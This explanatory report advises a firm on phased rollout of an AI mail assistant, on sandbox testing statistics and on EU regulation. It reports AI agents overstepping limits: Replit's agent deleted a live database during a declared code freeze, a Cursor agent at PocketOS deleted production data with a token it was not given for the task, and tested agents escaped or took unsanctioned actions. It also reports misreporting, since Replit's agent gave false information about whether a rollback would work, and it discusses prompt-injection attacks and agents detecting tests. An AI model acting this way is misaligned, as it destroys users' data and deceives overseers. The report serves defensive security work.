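The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies recommends deploying tools in phases that gradually increase their access and autonomy. Continuous evaluation should determine when to expand a tool's role and when to withdraw permissions after a failure. The agencies do not specify the number of phases or a pass mark for any of them, so each organisation has to choose its own.

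Organisations should at first use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, starting with clearly defined ones. They should also consider simplifying repetitive tasks or dropping them, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent.

The agencies want agents tested in a sandbox before production, including with deliberate attacks. They also want evaluators to test an agent at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, models and access. It makes sense to repeat the tests at each stage, because an assistant that behaved well when it could only draft messages may behave differently once it can send them. The agencies acknowledge that such tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. In their view, these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

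Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as needed. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, a permission check for each request, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments through it.

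The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and how easily someone could undo them. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, such as deleting critical records, resetting a system or sending data out of the network. Organisations should also be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Until standards mature, the agencies put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

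Read literally, the guidance would rule out an assistant that reads the mail of 2,000 people, because much of that mail is sensitive. The agencies may not intend the limit to be permanent. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using agents for cyber defence, which is not low-risk work. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the directorate asked for autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance mature. A firm that goes further than the May guidance should still record that it did so and why.

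### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text that the agent read. The agent could reach live data because the app used a single database for development and production. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility.

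The agent then gave Lemkin false information about the damage. It said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports. It also said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. News reports repeated that explanation, but it is weak evidence of the cause because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode that lets the agent discuss changes without making them. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so it could tell users how to restore their data. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion, but points out that a planning mode does not enforce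 a freeze.

Replit's current documentation describes an arrangement much like the middle stages of a rollout. The agent reads the production database through a read-only copy and cannot modify the original. When a new version of an app would change the database's structure, Replit flags changes that could remove data. The user can try the app on a temporary, isolated copy of production, and Replit applies the changes only after the user approves them. These steps repeat for every release that changes the database's structure, so staging continues after the first approval.

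The arrangement still depends on the person who approves. For example, if a user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data in it. An app may also use an outside database that the user connected, which these protections may not cover. Replit therefore explains how to check which database an app uses, by looking for a record recently created in the live app and then comparing the connection addresses. A similar check before the trial could have shown Lemkin that the two databases were the same.

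### A staging environment with a key to production

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026 even though it had a separate staging environment, where developers try changes before release. The programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found a mismatch in some credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

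The AI agent deleted a volume that held production data, using an unrelated access token it had found on the user's machine. The token worked for everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and car rental companies temporarily lost access to their bookings.

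Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command deleted the volume immediately. The command also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway kept separate off-site backups for disasters, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to programs too.

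Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames an industry that connects agents to production faster than it builds safeguards. Abdelwahab puts more weight on the agents, which often do not distinguish staging from production as a person would. Either way, a narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to undo.

The case also shows that an environment called a sandbox may not be isolated from production. Any password or token on the test machine that works on production connects the two, even if the network diagram shows them as separate. Before a trial, the team should search the machine for every password and token, including those left by earlier projects, and find out what each can do.

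A team can't know whether it can roll back until it has tried restoring its data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent at another company, running Claude Opus 5, that mistook production for a test environment and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Keeping the sandbox after release

Makers of programming agents have built sandboxes into their released products rather than using them only for testing, partly because asking a person to approve each action works badly at scale. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless. But Cursor also describes users who stop inspecting requests carefully, especially when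 they run several agents at once.

A sandbox lets an agent work freely inside a boundary and ask permission only when it needs to cross it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These are the companies' own figures and they count different things, so they do not show which sandbox is better. Both measure interruptions rather than harm, so the case for better security is indirect. A developer who used to see 100 requests a day and now sees 16 has more time to read each one, and the boundary still applies when the developer does not read them.

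The details of a sandbox's boundary matter because an action allowed inside it can have effects outside it later. In the code editor Zed, the default sandbox stops the agent from writing outside the project's folders or making network requests. The agent can request wider access if it gives a reason, but it can never request write access to a folder called .git, which holds the project's history. According to Zed, this is because the folder can also contain scripts that later run outside the sandbox. Mail-forwarding rules pose a similar risk with an AI office assistant. If the assistant is allowed to create one, it can send a client's mail out of the firm for months without taking any further action.

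Cursor lets a company's administrators set lists of permitted and forbidden sites for all the company's agents. A firm should prefer this to individual settings, because otherwise one employee can give an agent that reads confidential mail access to the whole internet. Such a list might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, though. Developers who deploy software to Railway would have good reason to put Railway on the list, and the deletion request would then have gone to a permitted address. A firm therefore needs narrow credentials and a delay on deletion as well as a sandbox.

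Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The firm should ask for a written description of the sandbox's boundary before buying a product.

### The stages at a firm of 2,000 people

The numbers below are illustrative, and a firm with more sensitive mail would choose stricter ones. The condition for rolling back matters as much as the condition for moving on, and the team should write both down before the stage begins, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep a popular tool running.

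**Synthetic data.** The team tests the assistant on the invented mailbox, using the hostile emails and planted secrets. The team moves to the next stage once the assistant has passed a full repeat of the tests after the last fix. If any traffic reaches a real outside address that is not on the approved list, the team stops, rebuilds the sandbox and discards every result since the last successful network check.

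**Public data.** Ten testers spend two weeks giving the assistant the firm's brochures, published tenders and public mailing-list archives to see whether it can handle long threads and bad formatting. If somebody uploads a confidential file, the team deletes it, asks the vendor to do the same, and goes back to testing with invented emails until it has a technical block on uploads.

**Copy of live work.** Ten volunteers let the team copy a week of their mail, along with the shared files they can open. The assistant drafts replies that nobody sends, and reviewers compare them with what the volunteers wrote. This could reveal problems that the invented mailboxes did not contain. For example, a draft reply about holiday dates might include a salary list from an over-shared folder. If a draft contains anything its recipient should not see, the team pauses the stage, corrects the folder's permissions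 or the assistant's settings, and restarts it with a new week of mail.

The files that ten people can open may be a large part of the firm's records, so this copy needs the same protection as the originals and a deletion date. The alternative is to run the assistant on the live system and show its output only to the reviewers. This avoids a second copy but gives the assistant live access earlier. It may be the only practical choice for a tool that runs in the vendor's cloud.

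**Read-only access.** Twenty volunteers use the assistant for 20 working days. It cannot send mail, open outside links, or access the personnel, legal and board mailboxes. Each volunteer makes ten requests a day, for a total of 4,000. That gives the firm about a 55% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 5,000 requests. If all 2,000 employees used the assistant at the same rate, such a failure would occur about four times a day.

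The team plants secrets in the volunteers' real mailboxes and watches for them in outgoing traffic. If one appears, or if a user receives text from a file they aren't allowed to open, an administrator withdraws the assistant's access to every mailbox and cancels its tokens. The administrator should do this in the firm's own account system to avoid waiting for the vendor to respond. The firm moves to the next stage only after a drill in which the administrator completes both steps in less than ten minutes.

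**Write access with approval.** A hundred employees can now send the assistant's drafts after reading them. The assistant can move messages between folders, but it cannot permanently delete them, share files or create forwarding rules. If each employee approves 15 drafts a day, that makes 1,500 approvals, and some will be careless.

The team can measure how reliably employees catch bad drafts by adding 50 flawed ones to the drafts they review, such as one with another client's contract attached, all addressed to mailboxes the firm controls. If employees approve more than five of them, the firm should not count approval as a safeguard. It could then stop requiring approval for short internal replies, so that employees concentrate on messages with attachments that go to outsiders. The firm should tell employees that it runs these tests, but not when.

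If a real message exposes client data to an outsider who shouldn't see it, all 100 users go back to read-only access while the team finds out why. Before continuing, the team also deletes a test mailbox and restores it from a backup that the assistant's credentials cannot reach.

**General use.** The firm adds one department at a time, adding the most sensitive mailboxes last or excluding them permanently. The list of approved sites and the ban on permanent deletion stay in place, and the firm limits how many messages the assistant can send outside the firm each hour. If the assistant exposes confidential data in a department, the firm returns it to read-only access there, or across the whole firm if the cause could affect everyone.

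Each permission should also expire after six months unless a manager renews it, to avoid repeating the mistake in the agencies' procurement example. When the vendor changes the model, the 20 original volunteers should get the new version first, with read-only access. If the vendor updates all its customers at once, as many do, the team needs to rerun the synthetic tests that day and be ready to switch off sending for everyone until the results are in.

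## What a sandbox test can prove to a security review

Suppose the firm's team finishes its trial on invented mail and tells the manager who has to approve the next stage that no data left the sandbox in 300 sessions. That may be true, and the manager will probably take it to mean that the assistant is safe. How well the result supports that conclusion depends on what the assistant had a chance to do in those sessions and how closely they resembled real work.

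### Three claims in one sentence

Strictly, the team's sentence means only that the sandbox held, so nothing crossed the boundary except through exits the testers intended. The evidence is logs from outside the sandbox and a check of every service the sandbox can reach, so it mostly concerns the network engineers' work. A tool can behave badly while its sandbox holds. AISI reports that in its July tests no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The agents that misbehaved used the internet connection AISI had deliberately left open.

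The manager may hear a different claim, that the assistant did not try to leak anything. To support that claim, the team needs a record of attempts, including failed ones, and should count only the sessions in which the assistant had something to leak. If the assistant opened a document with a planted secret in 212 of the 300 sessions, the other 88 did not test whether it keeps secrets.

The manager wants to know whether the assistant will leak data in production. A sandbox test can predict this only to the extent that production resembles the test in its data, users, attackers and software, and the vendor can change the model overnight. No number of clean sessions can prove that the assistant won't leak, but they can put an upper bound on how often it is likely to leak if conditions stay the same.

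Whether the sandbox worked and whether the assistant behaved well are separate claims, and one can be true when the other is false. If the assistant tries to send out a client's file and the sandbox blocks it, the sandbox has worked but the assistant has misbehaved. If testers forget to close a connection and the assistant never uses it, the sandbox has failed even though the assistant has done nothing wrong.

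### Which environment can answer which question

The review has to answer five questions about the assistant. An administrator can answer some of them without running it, through a configuration audit of its permissions, settings and network rules. The other three environments in the table are a sealed sandbox, a sandbox whose stand-in services record everything, and a limited trial on live systems.

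| Review question | Configuration audit | Sealed sandbox | Sandbox with recorded stand-ins | Limited live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data can the tool reach? | Best source, if the list of permissions is complete | Only what testers put there | Whether it respects a copied permission structure | Which over-shared files appear in its answers |
| Where can data go? | The permitted exits, but not unknown ones | Whether the boundary blocks traffic | Best source for the route and contents of an attempted leak | Real destinations, but any leak is real |
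| What can the tool change? | Best source for its powers to send, delete and share | Its changes to invented records | What it does after an action succeeds | Whether people catch its mistakes |
| How does it behave under attack? | Nothing | Often only the first step | Best source for attacks that testers can write | Its response to real attackers, who may not turn up |
| Would anybody notice a failure and undo it? | Whether logs and backups exist | Whether blocked traffic raises an alarm | How staff respond to a staged leak | Best source, because real staff do real work |

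The audit should come first because it takes little effort and cannot harm anybody. It can also come closest to certainty. An assistant without permission to delete mail cannot delete it, however badly it behaves, unless it finds another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

The sealed sandbox is a good place to find crude failures, such as an assistant that obeys every hostile email, and to confirm that the boundary works before the team adds anything behind it. However, it is not the best source of answers to any of the five questions.

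### How much 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose the assistant leaks with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an assistant leaks nothing in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is 0.99%, or about 1%. An assistant that leaked in 1% of runs would still get through 300 runs without a leak about one time in 20. When a test finds no leaks, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.

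If each of the firm's 2,000 employees used the assistant five times a day, a 1% leak rate across those 10,000 uses would mean 100 leaks a day. The real number could be zero, but the manager should know that up to 100 a day is still plausible after a trial with no leaks in 300 sessions.

If only 212 sessions gave the assistant a secret to leak, the bound rises to 1.4% of such sessions. It rises again if the team's search misses some leaks. For example, if the search catches only 80% of leaks, a bound of 1% rises to about 1.25%.

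The team would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one leak a day. A well-funded team could have enough computing power for this, since Tencent runs millions of sandboxes a day, but writing 30,000 different realistic situations is much harder.

When some runs do fail, the team can calculate a range for the failure rate. AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small counts, is

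(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives a range of about 4.5% to 14.4%. A simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 3.3% to 13.1% here, but with one failure in 35 runs it produces a lower limit below zero, which is impossible.

The 8.2% figure also combines seven models that behaved very differently. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and the rate for the other five together could be as high as 6.6%. A firm choosing a product built on one of these models would learn little from the combined rate.

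### When runs are not independent

These formulas assume that runs are independent and have the same outcome probabilities. A team that writes 30 hostile emails and tries each ten times has 300 runs, but the ten runs with the same email will tend to have similar results. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per email and ρ (rho) measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

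| Result of the trial | 95% upper bound | Leaks a day at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks in 300 independent runs | 1.0% | 100 |
| One leak in 300 independent runs | 1.6% | 160 |
| No leaks with 30 emails tried ten times each, ρ = 0.5 | 5.3% | 530 |
| No leaks with 30 emails tried ten times each, ρ = 1 | 9.5% | 950 |
| No leaks in 30,000 independent runs | 0.01% | 1 |

If repeats always turn out the same, the team has really tested 30 situations. More emails would then help much more than more repeats.

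AISI's runs were also related because some agents reused accounts and instructions that others had left on GitHub. AISI describes the 19 unsanctioned actions as a few connected behaviours, not separate incidents. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used another developer's leftover token to check whether a system inside the practice network was contacting GitHub for updates. That token would not have been there if AISI had tested Sol alone, so Sol's result depends partly on what else AISI was testing.

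Ten connected failures provide less information than ten independent ones, so the uncertainty range is probably wider than 4.5% to 14.4%. To work out how much wider, AISI would need to know which runs would have gone wrong anyway.

Assistants in production can also affect one another through shared files. If the assistants for 2,000 employees read the same folders, one of them could save a hostile instruction in a document that hundreds of others open. An average leak rate of 1% could then mean several weeks without a leak followed by thousands in a day. Resetting the sandbox between runs makes them more independent but prevents the team from seeing this kind of spread. The team therefore needs a few trials in which many assistants share files, and should count each trial as one observation, however many assistants take part.

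### Attackers who adapt

Attackers don't choose attacks at random, so an average success rate over many attacks isn't useful. Suppose the team tests 30 hostile emails ten times each, and 29 never work while the other works three times. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who finds the one that works will send only that email, and if it works 30% of the time, ten copies have about a 97% chance of causing at least one leak.

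An attacker can succeed by sending many emails, even if no single email is especially effective. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, writing to 300 employees gives the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one leak. That 1% is also about the highest success rate still plausible after 300 test runs without a leak, so those runs can't rule out this risk.

Abdelnabi and colleagues object that benchmarks typically report a single run or an average, which hides the variation that matters most for security. They want evaluators to run each task several times and report the worst result, the spread and how often serious failures occur. The firm would therefore list the success rate of each hostile email separately.

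However, an attacker may be able to achieve a far worse result than any on a fixed list. An ordinary list would probably not have included EchoLeak, for example. The firm can hire a skilled tester to attack the assistant for a week and change the approach after each failure. If the tester never succeeds, that result has no confidence interval, but it may be better evidence of how well the assistant would withstand a determined attacker than hundreds of runs of the same emails.

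Test results also go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers spent over a decade using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s that were obsolete within two years. They suggest updating security benchmarks the way statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index. The firm could do this on a small scale by adding recent attacks from its spam filter to its tests each month.

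### An example of a carefully limited claim

The team's report will be much more useful if it states what the test did not establish. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) does this unusually well. The benchmark tests whether programming agents correctly use what they learned in earlier sessions. In a typical task, a reviewer tells the agent to use an arbitrary marker, and the agent has to reproduce it exactly in a later session. If the agent could find the marker in a file, the task would not test its memory.

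Singh therefore states that the agents' containers do not include the benchmark's own code, hidden checks or reference solutions, and adds in the same sentence that "we do not claim network isolation". This does not mean that any agent cheated online, but a sceptic would know to check the network.

Singh is just as careful with the results. A table lists each group of claims, whether Singh tested it, the evidence and the outcome. When one memory system passed 95 of 180 runs and a simpler one passed 89, Singh reported that the study failed to find a difference, which is a weaker claim than saying the systems are equally good. The 180 runs came from 60 tasks repeated three times, and the statistical test accounts for that grouping. In a later round, several configurations of commercial memory products failed checks before the evaluation started, and Singh lists them as unavailable instead of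 counting them as losses.

Careful wording does not make a claim true, and these are one independent researcher's statements about the researcher's own benchmark. But a precise claim is much easier to check. The firm's team could write something similar:

"In 300 sessions in November, the assistant sent none of our planted secrets to a stand-in service. It opened a document containing a secret in 212 of them. We tried 30 hostile emails ten times each. We do not claim that the assistant would resist other attacks, that the vendor's servers keep no copies of our data, or that these results apply to later versions."

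That takes a little longer to read than "no data left the sandbox", but the manager is less likely to misunderstand it.

### The case for a sealed start

One view is that a sealed test is the only responsible way to begin, and that a clean result can support a conditional approval. The best argument for this view is that nobody knows before the first test how often the assistant misbehaves, and people outside the firm who might receive its messages have not agreed to take that risk. AISI's test came close to harming such people, and their own caution helped protect them.

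A sealed test can also support an approval directly if the firm keeps the same boundary in production, because evidence that the sandbox held is then also evidence about production. Suppose the firm approves an assistant that only summarises internal files and can contact nothing except the vendor's model. With that boundary in place, the firm would not have to rely on the assistant's good behaviour to keep data from anyone but the vendor.

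This is convincing for a tool that can work inside a closed boundary, but much less so for a mail assistant. To be fully useful, a mail assistant has to write to outsiders, so the firm would have to open the boundary where leaks are most likely. A sealed test might reasonably support approving the assistant to draft replies that employees copy and send themselves, but letting it send mail would require new evidence.

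### The case that sealed tests certify only the sandbox

The opposing view is that a clean result from a sealed test gives almost no information about the tool. Sealing the network removes many of the conditions in which a tool leaks, so even a dangerous one will probably pass. The tool may also behave better because it detects the test. Worse, an official-looking report could make the manager less careful than if there had been no test.

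Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is leaky. A safe assistant passes a sealed test 99% of the time, and a leaky one passes 90% of the time because it rarely gets as far as leaking. After a pass, the chance that the assistant is safe is 99 / (99 + 90), or about 52%, only slightly above the 50% before the test.

With stand-in services, the leaky assistant can get past the first step and leak during the test. If it now passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the assistant being tested is safe to 99 / (99 + 20), or about 83%.

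But the objection goes too far if it also dismisses failed tests. On the same numbers, a leaky assistant fails the sealed test 10% of the time and a safe one fails 1% of the time, so an assistant that fails has about a 91% chance of being leaky. Failing a sealed test can therefore be a good reason to reject or repair a tool, even when passing is a poor reason to approve it. The test also takes few resources to run, and it doesn't harm outsiders if the seal is sound.

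The firm does not have to choose between a sealed test and an open one, because stand-in services recover much of the evidence a sealed test misses without putting strangers at risk. They still cannot show how the assistant would handle the firm's own forgotten files or an attack nobody has thought of. Published tests may not help much with the final decision either, since Abdelnabi and colleagues know of no benchmark for security agents that measures both whether an agent is effective and whether it is safe to deploy.

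### Who checks the evaluator

All of this assumes that the evaluator ran the test properly. Outside evaluators are supposed to be a check on developers, but Anthropic discovered the failures at Irregular by searching its own records, and Irregular notified OpenAI only after hearing from Anthropic.

OpenAI responded in August by announcing a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover OpenAI's expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test. Irregular is writing a paper on containment, and OpenAI plans to contribute. These steps are sensible, but the companies helping to write the rules were involved in the failures the rules are meant to prevent.

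AISI announced that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope. The scope matters. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, covered only one week. METR also uses AISI's Inspect framework, so both could overlook the same weakness in it. METR is still well placed to examine AISI's judgement and procedures, and few other organisations have the necessary experience.

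A grader can be wrong too. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a faulty program while looking for flaws in other software. The agent's program crashes, and the grader counts the crash as a flaw in the software being tested. They also suggest hiding unique values in parts of the test environment that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one of these values appears in an agent's answer, the evaluator should not trust the score.

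The firm can check its own test in a similar way. Someone outside the team could plant leaks in ten session records, rewording some of them, and see how many the team finds. That person should not be the manager who wants to buy the assistant. If the team finds only six, its "no leaks" result is considerably weaker than it looked. When reading a vendor's safety report, the firm should ask who chose the tests, who could see the full records, and whether the evaluator was free to publish bad results.

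### What NIST and ISO standards ask for

NIST's guide to assessing the controls in its security catalogue describes three ways to gather evidence: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. A sandbox trial provides only test evidence. For systems whose failure could do serious damage, NIST also expects independent assessors.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations measure an AI system's performance in conditions similar to those where they will use it, and document how far the results might not apply elsewhere. A sealed sandbox differs from an office in many ways, so a firm relying on sandbox results would need to document many limits.

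ISO, the international standards body, sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security in ISO/IEC 27001 and AI in ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls for separating test systems from production and protecting test data. ISO/IEC 42001 includes one for defining and documenting how the organisation tests its AI systems.

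Vendors often put such certificates in their sales material. A certificate is evidence that the vendor has a testing process and keeps records of it, but not that this particular assistant resisted a hostile email. The firm can ask for the records behind the certificate. None of these NIST and ISO documents sets a minimum number of runs or an acceptable leak rate, so the firm has to choose its own figures and explain them.

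### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Regulators have begun to examine the laboratories' containment too. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. In early December, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission found a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

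The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for advanced models, had already received documents that both companies provided voluntarily but considered them insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that in its first requests to leading developers, the office asked whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. A good answer would address whether the sandbox holds but would not establish how the models behave.

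The legal dispute is about whether the Act covers such tests at all, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. AI Act Explorer's *Article 2* reproduces two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models created and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

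The argument for exempting the laboratories is that the incidents happened during tests and that one of OpenAI's models was never meant for release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing things on the market. According to Gori, experts have not yet agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a company is still testing. The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not cover models used only inside a company, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

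The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the Commission's position the same way. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. This could matter a great deal in the OpenAI case, because OpenAI's internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

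In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads the Act's scientific exemption narrowly. The word "sole" seems to exclude a model that a company also uses for other purposes, and research aimed at improving a product does not appear to count as scientific research. This reading is supported by an explanatory recital in the Act, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, according to which other AI systems used for research remain subject to the rules. Pistillo finds it much less clear which activities Article 2(8) exempts before a company starts using a model internally.

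Pistillo also compares the AI Act with the EU's rules on chemicals, which treat scientific research more leniently if it takes place "under controlled conditions". On this analogy, good containment would be part of the reason for the exemption, and a laboratory whose agents reached strangers' servers would have a weaker claim to it. Pistillo admits it is uncertain how far the comparison should guide interpretation of the Act.

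The scientific exemption looks like a weak defence for companies that build commercial products, but the exemption for testing before release is harder to dismiss. An accidental attack on a real company has real-world effects, but it is less clear that it turns a supposedly closed exercise into "testing in real-world conditions", a phrase that seems to describe trials a developer sets up deliberately. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if a company successfully claimed the exemption in Article 2(8), the same article would require its tests to comply with other EU law.

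For a buyer, the rules on reporting may matter more than the fines. Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the law may not cover future ones. The firm could therefore ask the vendor for a contractual promise to disclose any incident in which the assistant's underlying model reached outside systems during testing, whether or not the law requires a report.
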